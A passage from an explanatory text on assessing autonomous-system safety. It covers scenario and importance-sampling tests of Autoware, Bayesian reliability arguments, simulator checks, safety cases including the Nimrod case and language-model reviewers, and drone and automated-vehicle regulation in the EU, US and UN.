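In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 such skills. To test how it reacts to a car cutting in, they extracted 11,701 real examples from recorded traffic. They graded each possible case by how hard the tested car would have to brake, then sampled the difficult cases more often. They ran each selected case three times in simulation and counted a collision in any run as a failure.

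Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It had no collisions in 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of the 33 cases without a crosswalk. When a car cut in, Autoware usually reacted far more cautiously than a person would, which avoids a collision but may surprise the driver behind.

A scenario test shows where a system is weak, but it does not give an accident rate. Even if the 50 crosswalk cases were a random sample of real encounters, passing all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. A scenario catalogue also contains only the cases somebody thought to include. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, draft UN guidance for automated cars suggests judging coverage by road environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rules, and notes that none of these is enough alone.

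### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does produce a rate. Engineers make rare dangers common in a simulator, then correct the result for how rare they really are.

Suppose someone walks under the parcel on one drop in 2,000, and the winch fails to stop in time in 2% of those cases. The true accident rate is one in 100,000 drops. An ordinary simulation would need 10 million drops to produce about 100 accidents, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. If the simulator instead puts a person under the parcel on half of all drops, 10,000 drops also produce about 100 accidents. Each of them then counts as only 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001 of an accident:

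100 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

The owner gets the same estimate from a thousandth of the drops. If later records show that people walk under the parcel four times as often as assumed, the owner can multiply the weight by four without rerunning the simulator.

The reduction in test drops applies only to the danger that the owner chose to exaggerate. The other 5,000 drops had nobody underneath. If none of them went wrong, the zero-failure rule excludes an accident rate above about one in 1,700 for such drops, which is 60 times the estimate. The tests could easily miss a rare fault in the winch. The owner would need about 300,000 ordinary drops to rule out such faults at a rate above one in 100,000.

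Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole journeys. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, where other cars were trained to make dangerous moves at the worst moments. After correcting for the added danger, the researchers estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Software that bad would probably have crashed within days of ordinary simulated driving, so the result is a weak test of the method. Software that crashed as rarely as a human driver would provide a better test.

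### Searches for failures

The same traffic also exposed faults that nobody had listed. At one small roundabout, Autoware tried to steer round a car that had edged in, but an error in its planning software made it stop for good. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware kept its right of way in a roundabout while an aggressive driver pulled out, and the cars collided.

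Some engineers use a program to search for conditions that make the system fail, instead of testing it statistically. For the parcel drone, the program might vary the sun, the wind and the colour of a blanket, keeping the changes that bring the parcel closer to a person. Such a search can find a bad combination much faster than random trials. But finding 40 failures this way does not show how often they would happen in service, because the search favours conditions that lead to failure.

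### Using earlier evidence conservatively

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything the owner knew before the first flight, including the design reviews, the tests of the network and the record of similar aircraft. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the flight hours. The danger is that the result may simply reflect an assessor's optimistic starting opinion.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed it for critical software. The assessor states only one belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable assumptions that fit this belief. If the belief is right, the rate is exactly ε. If it is wrong, the rate is just above the limit r, where a bad system has the best chance of producing a clean record. After T hours without a failure,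 the remaining probability that the fleet breaks the limit is at most:

(1 − θ)e<sup>−rT</sup> / [ (1 − θ)e<sup>−rT</sup> + θe<sup>−εT</sup> ]

Suppose the limit r is one loss of control in 10,000 hours, and the earlier evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that the fleet is ten times better than that. The fleet then needs about 8,300 hours, or 52 days, without a loss of control to bring the remaining doubt down to 5%. If the assessor were only 50% sure, the fleet would need about 32,700 hours, slightly more than under the zero-failure rule. Nearly all of the saving comes from the initial 90%, so the owner has to justify that figure as carefully as the flight record.

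The method helps more with moderate targets than with extreme ones. Before any flights, an assessor would need very strong reasons to believe that a system would fail only once per billion hours. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds.

### Checking the simulator

Simulator results are useful only if the simulator behaves like the real world in the ways that affect the test. Engineers check this by running the same situation in both and comparing the outcomes, first for separate parts, such as the camera or the vehicle's motion, and then for the whole system.

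Liu and colleagues checked their simulated human drivers against crash records from Michigan. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles and the real ones had 3.00, with a similar mix of crash types. These figures show how realistic the simulated traffic was, but not how realistically the simulation represented Autoware. The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true position of every object, so the estimated crash rate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect an object. They also ran Autoware in a real car on the test track among virtual vehicles and saw similar crashes, but they did not publish a crash rate for the track to compare with the simulated one.

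A small gap in one quantity can hide a larger one in another. The F-16 safety filter, for example, kept within its altitude limits but slightly exceeded its g-force limits. Similarly, a simulator might reproduce the parcel drone's flight perfectly but render wet grass so badly that the network's choices in simulation would be no guide to its choices in real flight.

The comparison flights also limit how small a risk the owner can claim. Suppose the owner picks 300 simulated drops at random, repeats them in real gardens, and finds that every outcome matches. By the zero-failure rule, the simulator and reality could still disagree on up to 1% of drops, which is a thousand times the accident rate of one in 100,000 from the importance-sampling example. The owner could narrow this gap by comparing measurements that vary on every drop, such as the parcel's drift and the winch's stopping distance,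 and by repeating the cases that came closest to an accident.

The draft UN regulation on automated driving requires virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The combination makes sense because road tests can expose errors in the simulator, and the simulator can cover situations too dangerous to stage.

### Reading a test report

If the parcel fleet's owner reports 10,000 flight hours without a loss of control, that record doesn't prove that the fleet meets the limit of one loss per 10,000 hours. A fleet exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of the same record, and a fleet with twice that rate of losses would have a 14% chance. With 95% confidence, the record shows only that the fleet loses control no more than about once per 3,300 hours.

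The reviewer should then ask which software version was running during those hours. If the current version accounts for only 2,000 of them, the figure drops to one in about 670 unless the owner can show that the earlier hours still count. The flights should also match the operating domain. A fleet approved for 10 m/s winds needs a fair share of its test hours in such winds, and the report should state how many.

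The reviewer should next check how the owner defined a failure. For example, if the supervisor stopped an aircraft just before it left its permitted area, somebody had to decide whether that counted as a loss of control. Ideally, the owner wrote the rule before the flights, and people with no stake in the result applied it. The reviewer should also see the original plan for when to stop testing and every flight the owner left out, with the reason. The draft UN guidance asks manufacturers to explain the root cause of any collision in testing that involves the automated system, and parcel-drone owners could do the same.

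To judge simulated results, the reviewer needs to know which parts of the aircraft were real, which data the engineers used to tune the simulator, and whether they checked it against different data. An authority can also choose some tests itself, including ones at and beyond the edge of the operating domain. If a search of thousands of simulated drops found no failures, the reviewer can ask the owner to plant a known fault in the software and run the search again. If the search misses the planted fault, it is poor evidence that the software has no others.

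## Writing and reviewing the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the parcel fleet, it would explain what the test reports together show about safety. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard gave it its present form, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument. A UN regulation on automated driving now requires a safety case.

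### The parts of a case

The usual way to draw a safety case is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the York research. The main claim is at the top, and arrows lead down through smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence. The examples below are about the parcel drone's winch.

| Part | Shape in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, or "goal": a statement that is true or false | Rectangle | The winch stops when the parcel touches something |
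| Context: what the claim covers | Rounded rectangle | The current winch software, with parcels up to 2 kg |
| Argument, or "strategy": how smaller claims support a larger one | Parallelogram | Consider hard, soft and moving surfaces separately |
| Evidence, or "solution" | Circle | A report on 600 lowering tests |
| Assumption: something the author accepts without evidence | Oval marked "A" | Customers do not hold the line |

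A reviewer can use the drawing to quickly spot a claim with nothing beneath it, but not to judge whether the 600 tests were any good.

### A case for the parcel drop

Nobody can prove that a drone will never drop a parcel on a person, so the owner needs a more modest claim, for example that no more than one in a million drops within the approved operating domain seriously injures someone. At 500 deliveries a day, that would allow one serious injury about every five and a half years. The owner could support this claim with four smaller ones.

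| Smaller claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network rarely chooses a spot with a person on it | Tests on held-out gardens, data records, robustness tests | The test gardens show people as the drones will find them |
| The heat sensor detects most of the people the network misses | Trials that count the people both miss | The trials include people under blankets |
| A parcel that touches someone does not seriously hurt them | Winch tests and a trusted limit on winch speed | A contact that is harmless in tests is harmless to a small child |
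| The parcel does not fall off its line | A fault tree and load tests on the hook | Depot staff attach every parcel correctly |

The supervisor does not appear in the table because the owner claims no credit for the supervisor's vigilance.

The owner can find the assumption that matters most by working out what happens if each one is false. Suppose that somebody is lying on the best-looking patch in one garden in 50. On the earlier figures, the network and the heat sensor both miss one person in 100,000 if their misses are independent. The drone then lowers a parcel onto someone on one drop in 5 million, and the fleet meets its target even without the winch. But if blankets hide people from both, so that both miss one person in 5,000, the drone lowers a parcel onto someone on one drop in 250,000. That is four times the target, so the winch has to prevent serious injury in at least three out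 of four contacts. The winch is also the only protection for someone who walks under the parcel after the drone has chosen its spot.

The safety case therefore depends most on the assumption about the small child. The owner could test this assumption fairly cheaply with dummies of different sizes, but only if somebody has written it down. Under UK government guidance on military safety cases, authors should state assumptions about matters such as staff numbers, training and time in service, which are easy to overlook because they describe people rather than the machine.

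### UL 4600, SACE and AMLAS

The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, in 2020. Phil Koopman wrote the original draft. The standard requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover, from sensor faults to maintenance mistakes, but leaves the design and the test methods to the developer. Its long lists of prompts are most useful for finding omissions.

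The University of York's SACE (safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments) is a procedure for building the safety case. As McDermid and colleagues describe it, engineers start with the operating context, because the same humanoid robot poses different hazards in a factory than in a retirement home. They then identify hazardous scenarios, decide how the system will stay safe in them, and turn those decisions into requirements and a design. The remaining phases cover failures, operation outside the intended domain (for the parcel drone, this might be a snowstorm that begins mid-flight), and verification. At the end of each phase, the engineers fill in a GSN template with the documents they have produced.

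AMLAS, also from York, does the same for a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers begin it when SACE's design phase reaches a part that uses machine learning. Much of the evidence is the same as for EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS ties each item to a hazard of the whole machine. An overall error rate of 0.5% would not be enough for the drop network, for example. The owner would need separate limits for choosing a flower bed and for choosing a child, because the second error is far more serious.

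The three fit together well. The parcel fleet's owner could build the case with SACE, use AMLAS for the branch of the case that covers the network, and check the result against UL 4600's lists to see what is missing. None of them provides an acceptable accident rate, so the owner would still have to defend the one-in-a-million target.

### Waymo's readiness framework

Developers rarely publish a complete safety case. Aurora publishes the framework of claims behind its safety case. Waymo has published the criteria it uses to decide whether a new version of its system may carry passengers without a driver, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail.

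Some of the twelve criteria concern the engineering work, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and resolved known bugs. Others concern the car's behaviour, including its predicted collision rate, whether it follows traffic rules, how it drives near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often it stops where it should not. Each criterion has an owner, who reports to a committee of senior managers. The committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also limit the number of miles, divide them between cities, or release the software to a few cars first.

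The people who write the safety case explain why the twelve criteria are reasonable and check that staff apply them properly. They work separately from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. They also leave out the engineering work that comes before approval, and warn that the criteria are not sufficient on their own. Without the targets, outsiders can see that Waymo sets a limit on obstructive stops, but not whether the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut exceeded it. They also cannot tell how the board weighs a good result on one criterion against a poor one on another, because the final judgement is qualitative. The framework gives other developers a useful list of questions, but it is not evidence that Waymo has answered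 them well.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry, and the British government published its report in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

The Nimrod's safety case was completed in March 2005. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books from the review of the aircraft's loss. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. These included the fire hazard, which a Ministry of Defence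 team later classed as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to ask how later changes and incidents affected the aircraft's safety. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the air force had flown the aircraft much harder since the late 1990s, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

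In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in the safety case and very few even knew of it. He had seen GSN drawings several yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort. He wanted operators and maintainers to help write short cases, called "Risk Cases" so that authors would not assume safety at the outset. For the parcel fleet, that would mean asking the depot staff, who probably know how often a parcel is badly attached, and the supervisors, who have seen what customers do when a drone arrives.

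### When pieces of evidence share a weakness

A safety case can also go wrong when everyone is diligent. Suppose that two studies of the parcel drone's network, one with held-out photographs and one in a simulator, each leave a 10% doubt about whether it is good enough. Multiplying the doubts gives 1%. But the engineers built the simulated gardens from the same photographs, so both studies assume that the photographs resemble the gardens the fleet will visit. If each 10% includes a 5% chance that they do not, which would make both studies worthless, the combined doubt is about 5.3%. A third study with the same doubt and the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.0%, whereas multiplying the three doubts would give 0.1%.

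*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight. The safety case assumes that combining radar, a camera and other aircraft's position broadcasts makes obstacle detection more reliable. But when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies their shared errors. In glare or partial cloud, the drone could switch between "avoid" and "ignore". The proposed remedy of keeping the camera from pointing too near the sun should help with glare but does not fix poor calibration, so the doubt rightly remains open.

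### Recorded doubts and independent assessors

A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence does not establish it. For example, the owner's main claim would be rebutted if the drone had lowered a parcel onto a child, and undercut if the test set included nobody under a blanket.

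Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater. It records who raised the doubt, what it affects, when it applies, how the developers responded and what risk remains. They derived the card's contents from 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but have not yet studied how other engineers use it. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

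Counting resolved defeaters can give a misleading measure of confidence because some defeaters matter more than others. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method that reports the number resolved against the total. A case with 19 of 20 resolved looks strong by this measure, even if the unresolved one concerns the child under the blanket.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a fuller approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Safety case writers search for defeaters throughout development and record how they answered each one. They may also write a counter-case arguing that the main claim is false. For each piece of evidence, they consider how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a good drop network would pass a test on empty lawns 99% of the time and a bad one 90%. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely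 with the good network, so it is very weak evidence that the network is good. If the good network would pass a test with people under blankets 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, a pass is nine times as likely with the good network. This comparison discourages writers from piling up tests that even a bad system would probably pass.

Some doubts will remain, and the person who approves the system has to accept them openly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore judge a safety case by its supporting argument, the attempts to defeat it and the remaining doubts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats their view that no single number can represent confidence.

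Independent assessors also guard against wishful thinking, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they usually arrive late, when changes are expensive. The Nimrod case shows that formal independence is not enough. An assessor also needs time to read the evidence, the skill to challenge it and the freedom to refuse approval. After the Nimrod review, Britain set up an independent Military Aviation Authority, whose manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod case as an example of what to avoid.

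What the assessor examines matters as much. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and checked that they followed the procedures, and found that the programme met an industry guide and an international standard. Such an audit is useful because procedures only help if people follow them. But Haddon-Cave criticised military audits for examining the process and not the substance, and the same criticism may apply here, because the announcement does not report that the auditors judged whether the evidence shows the cars are safe enough.

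### Whether safety cases improve safety

There is little research on whether writing and reviewing safety cases prevents accidents, and Habli and colleagues judge the evidence to be poor. Their judgement carries some weight because they research safety cases at York, and Habli and Hawkins helped to develop SACE and AMLAS. The main review relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes. A controlled comparison would require a company to develop the same system twice, which managers are unlikely to approve.

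Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has gone further, arguing that safety cases can do harm by encouraging engineers to look for evidence that a system is safe. Other critics would rather spend the money on detailed standards for engineers to follow. Such standards work best for familiar technology, and nobody yet knows enough about learned components to write one for the parcel drone's network. Some form of safety argument is therefore hard to avoid for the network, even without proof that such arguments save lives.

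Habli and colleagues suggest studying how a safety case might help. One possibility is that writing it helps engineers understand their system better. If so, a safety case written by a consultant or a computer instead of the engineers would lose much of its value.

### Language models as authors and critics

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. In 2024 Mithila Sivakumar, Alvine Belle and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draft safety cases for three systems, including a lane-keeping system for cars, and compared the drafts with cases written by people. They found the drafts moderately accurate and reasonable. A moderately accurate draft may be more dangerous than a bad one, because a busy reviewer could accept it.

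Other trials use models to review safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and had several models apply them to GSN cases. Most did fairly well, but people still had to refine the reviews. Gohar and colleagues had earlier used a model to search two cases for defeaters (doubts about the argument), and it found both known defeaters and plausible new ones.

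Telling which of a model's objections matter is harder. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), two safety experts reviewed model-written defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and agreed only weakly about their quality. The paper proposes grading the defeaters with a trained classifier instead. A classifier would grade more consistently, but if experts disagree about what a good defeater is, nobody can be sure that its grades are right.

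Newer models are much more capable than those in the early trials and will probably find more flaws. The parcel fleet's owner would still do better to use them to look for flaws in the case than to write it, because a false reassurance written by a model could end up in the approved case, while a false objection would only waste an engineer's afternoon. The owner could first test the model by removing the assumption about the small child from a copy of the case and checking whether the model reports the omission.

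## Getting approval for aircraft, road vehicles and ships

The parcel fleet's owner has a safety case but still needs an authority's permission to fly, and the application would be very different in Lyon than in Dallas. The rules for driverless cars and autonomous ships differ even more. An applicant can work through any of these rules by asking the same five questions: who applies, what evidence they must provide, how safe the system must be, who is responsible when nobody controls it directly, and who checks.

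### Three categories of drone flight in the EU

EU law sorts drone flights by risk. Flights in the open category don't need permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 m of the ground and in the pilot's sight, and keep away from crowds. It must not carry dangerous goods or drop anything. A photographer filming a church roof would normally be in this category.

The certified category works much like crewed aviation. The aircraft and the operator each need a certificate, and any remote pilot needs a licence. The category covers drones that carry people, drones at least 3 m across that are designed to fly over crowds, and drones carrying dangerous goods that could hurt bystanders in a crash. An authority can also place an operation in this category if it decides that only certification would control the risk.

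The specific category covers everything in between, including the parcel fleet, which cannot be in the open category because it flies out of sight. The operator applies to the national aviation authority with a risk assessment, usually under the SORA method. At the fleet's assurance level, EASA must also examine the design. Operators can send a declaration instead of applying if their flights match one of two standard scenarios, but both require control of the ground below, which no operator has over a suburb. An experienced company can earn a certificate that lets it approve some of its own flights.

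The EU's drone rules assign responsibility using an unusual definition of autonomy, under which an operation is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. The parcel fleet's supervisor can order any aircraft to hold or land, so the fleet is not legally autonomous. The supervisor is therefore a remote pilot, who must monitor each aircraft's course and be able to change it at any time. Under EASA's AI guidance, the same person would be a safeguard who responds to alerts. The owner should settle this conflict with the authority before applying, because a supervisor watching 20 aircraft on a map cannot do a pilot's job for all of them. If nobody could intervene, the operator would have to assign each of the pilot's duties to someone or something else.

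### Part 108, the American proposal

American drone operators have so far needed individual permission to fly beyond visual line of sight. The existing rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, requires operators to keep the aircraft in view. The FAA had waived that limit more than 1,000 times by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. A 2024 statute, reproduced by PolicyRisk, requires the FAA to write a general rule for such flights that sets acceptable levels of risk. The FAA published its proposal, Part 108, in August 2025.

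Under the proposal, a permit covers lower-risk flights within fixed limits, and a certificate covers larger or riskier operations. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the limits, which suit the illustrative fleet well.

| | Limit for a parcel-delivery permit | The parcel fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with cargo | 55 lb (25 kg) | 15 kg, plus a parcel of up to 2 kg |
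| Aircraft in use | 100 | 20 |
| Population density | Category 3 of 5 | Suburbs |
| Speed | 87 knots (45 m/s) | 30 m/s at most |
| Height | Generally 400 feet (122 m) | About 100 m |

Supply Chain Dive reports that Category 3 includes suburban delivery areas and that the FAA expects permit holders to make most deliveries among single-family homes. If the owner bought 81 more aircraft or moved into a denser district, the fleet would need a certificate. The owner would then need a safety management system, an approved training programme and validation tests, and would face closer oversight.

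Like SORA's classes, these limits do not measure how well the aircraft makes decisions. Any check on the drop network would have to come from the rules for the aircraft itself.

Under the FAA's proposed rule, the manufacturer would apply for approval instead of the operator. It would design and test the drone against standards written by industry committees and accepted by the FAA, then send the FAA a declaration of compliance. The aircraft would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line Of Sight Operations* (2025) calls the result "airworthiness acceptance". In Europe, EASA would examine the design itself at the parcel fleet's risk level, so the American route would probably be faster but depend much more on the quality of the standards.

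### Supervisors in place of pilots

Part 108 would not require anyone to hold a pilot's certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs instead. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, and flight coordinators oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The company has primary responsibility. This suits the parcel fleet better than the EU's definition, because it doesn't treat one person as the pilot of 20 aircraft.

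Flight coordinators would give high-level commands, such as "return", but would not steer. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that many operators objected because a skilled pilot at the controls is a last safeguard. The objection is weaker for parcel drones, since a supervisor who needs 12 seconds to notice and answer an alert would add little by taking the controls. It is stronger for a fire crew that steers one drone through smoke, and the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the Forest Service, warned that the rule would shut down this kind of tactical work.

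The FAA would also have to approve each area where an operator wants to fly, which a coalition of operators criticized as another waiver system. Companies that inspect mines and power stations said that population density is a poor measure of risk on a fenced, guarded site. Fire departments and others with existing waivers found no clear way to carry them over.

The FAA missed the spring 2026 deadline that an executive order set for a final rule, and the 2024 law sets a later limit of 7 December. Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that on 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July. Until the FAA issues the rule, operators need waivers or exemptions.

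### The dispute over right of way

Small drones in the United States must currently give way to all other aircraft. The proposed Part 108, set out in FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), would give a drone right of way over a crewed aircraft except when the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or flying in the busy controlled airspace around larger airports, or when the two meet over the most densely populated areas. More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed this change.

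The broadcast is usually ADS-B, a radio signal that gives an aircraft's satellite-derived position, height and speed at least once a second. Many low-flying aircraft do not have it. The FAA considered requiring it for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost, according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* by AOPA, the main American association of private pilots. The agency planned instead to define a cheap portable device that would let a pilot keep right of way.

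Over most suburbs, an air ambulance without a transmitter would have to give way to the parcel drone. But the pilot might not know the drone was there, because the rules bar it from transmitting ADS-B. FAA officials fear that large numbers of drones would overload the frequency. Drones broadcast a separate signal, Remote ID, which helps police find the operator but was not designed to warn pilots.

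The encounter is one-sided, as the times involved show. Suppose the parcel drone at 25 m/s and a helicopter at 60 m/s fly straight at each other, closing at 85 m/s. The distances in the table below come from operators whom GAO interviewed or who commented on the proposal. GAO's source said "a few miles", which the table assumes to be three.

| How one aircraft detects the other | Distance | Time to collision |
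|---|---|---|
| The drone receives the helicopter's ADS-B signal | 3 miles (4.8 km) | 57 s |
| The helicopter receives the drone's Remote ID at a typical upper range | 1 mile (1.6 km) | 19 s |
| The same, over a suburb full of Wi-Fi | 100 feet (30 m) | 0.4 s |

Long-standing FAA advice allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. Without a receiver, the helicopter pilot would therefore have to spot the drone at about 1,060 m. At that distance a drone 2 m across looks as wide as a 1.3 mm bead held at arm's length, so the pilot may not see it in time to give way, even if the rules require it.

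The FAA also assumed that crewed aircraft cannot safely fly within 400 feet of a structure. Helicopter operators do so routinely to inspect power lines, fight fires and reach patients. Their trade association, Vertical Aviation International, found that a small sample of its members flew more than 40,000 hours a year this close to structures, according to Huber's *Part 108* (2025) in the association's magazine. Over 25,000 of those hours were within 50 feet of a structure, where the proposal would give drones priority and relax their duty to detect other aircraft. The association has an interest in the outcome, but its figures are enough to establish that these flights are common.

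The two sides disagree less than the volume of comments suggests, and mostly about who should pay for equipment. The delivery company Zipline also wants crewed aircraft to keep right of way, provided that they must all broadcast their position. Some commenters in crewed aviation replied that drone operators are the newcomers and should pay for detecting other aircraft.

### What GAO found about avoiding collisions

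GAO found that most FAA waivers relied on receiving ADS-B signals, which drone operators considered the most effective way to detect other aircraft. However, this method detects only aircraft that transmit. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and some police and military aircraft may switch theirs off. Hills can also block the signal at low altitude.

Sensors that work without a broadcast also have weaknesses. Cameras have trouble distinguishing aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. Private pilots' groups told GAO that combining ADS-B with one of these sensors would be safest, and FAA officials added that a second sensor would still work if somebody jammed satellite navigation. Drone companies answered that extra equipment makes the aircraft heavier, which makes a collision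 worse. That is true, but the added weight matters less if the equipment prevents most collisions. GAO gives no figures that would show which effect is larger.

The FAA eventually wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically and expects the first parts of such a system in about 2035. It says this will require new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO found that the FAA had not set clear roles or technical milestones for developing this technology. Its only recommendation was that the FAA set them, and the Department of Transportation agreed. The final version of Part 108 could therefore come almost a decade before the technology is ready.

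In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on position-sharing devices, asking, among other things, whether a device should warn its user that it has stopped working. Under the proposed rule, a pilot whose transmitter had failed without warning would expect every drone to give way, but no drone would receive the signal it needs to do so.

### The UN regulations on automated driving

For cars, the applicant is usually the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems, with largely the same technical content but different legal effects. The first is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan. If one country's authority approves a type of vehicle under it, the others that apply it generally have to accept that approval. The second is a global technical regulation, which countries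 such as the United States and China can also use. A country that votes for it must start its own procedure for adopting it but need not pass a new law.

The UN's earlier lane-keeping regulation, which used a modelled human driver, set pass marks for particular manoeuvres on motorways. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the forum had to amend it to allow speeds up to 130 km/h. Nobody could write a similar list of manoeuvres for a robotaxi that drives through a whole city.

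The new regulations instead set a general level of safety, at least that of a competent and careful human driver, which the manufacturer must demonstrate in four ways.

The company's safety management system sets out who is responsible for safety, how engineers identify and control risks, and how the company handles suppliers and software changes. The authority audits this system. An auditor might ask how engineers would receive a report that a car passed a stopped school bus, and who can halt the fleet in the meantime.

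The vehicle's safety case must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. This includes showing how the system follows traffic law, interacts with passengers and other road users, and reaches a minimal-risk condition.

Tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads show whether the vehicle behaves as the safety case predicts. If an authority finds unexpected behaviour in 50 test drives, the safety case may also be wrong about the thousands of situations that were not tested.

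Monitoring continues after approval, when the manufacturer must collect and report safety data. It is the only one of the four parts that can reveal a danger nobody had thought of.

The scheme's four parts make up for one another's weaknesses. A well-run company can still build an unsafe car, a persuasive safety case can rest on a false assumption, and a car can pass its tests by luck. But all four parts depend to some extent on the manufacturer's own information, so the scheme is least effective when a manufacturer withholds it.

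The regulations cover vehicles, not drivers' duties, so national law has to decide who is responsible for a collision or a traffic offence. The main international treaty on road traffic has long required every vehicle to have a driver, but an amendment in force since July 2022 lets an automated system meet that requirement if it complies with national rules. A UN vehicle regulation normally takes effect at least six months after countries receive notice of it, unless more than a fifth of them object, so this one would take effect in early 2027.

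### Self-certification in the United States

Since the 1960s, American carmakers have certified for themselves that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, rather than applying for federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some vehicles, tests them, and can order a recall if it finds a defect.

The standards cover brakes, lights, airbags and much else, but none sets requirements for how well an automated system must drive. A company can therefore take an ordinary car that meets the standards, add sensors and driverless software, and put it on the road without showing NHTSA any evidence of how well it drives. A pod with no steering wheel is harder to get on the road, even if it drives better, because several standards were written for vehicles with a person at the controls. Its maker needs an exemption, and the usual kind covers no more than 2,500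 vehicles a year.

Federal plans have focused on removing that obstacle. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would give it more information about their systems in return for easier exemptions. In September it announced work on three rules to adapt standards for features such as gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights to vehicles without manual controls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that House members put forward in early 2026, would go further by requiring a safety case nationwide.

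Any check before deployment comes from the states. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department for testing and for deployment, and from a second agency for paid rides. The motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, partly because it concluded the company had misrepresented safety information. Other states require much less, so the evidence a company must provide for the same car can vary by state.

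The rules on who is responsible can also change. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers send a violation notice to the manufacturer instead.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

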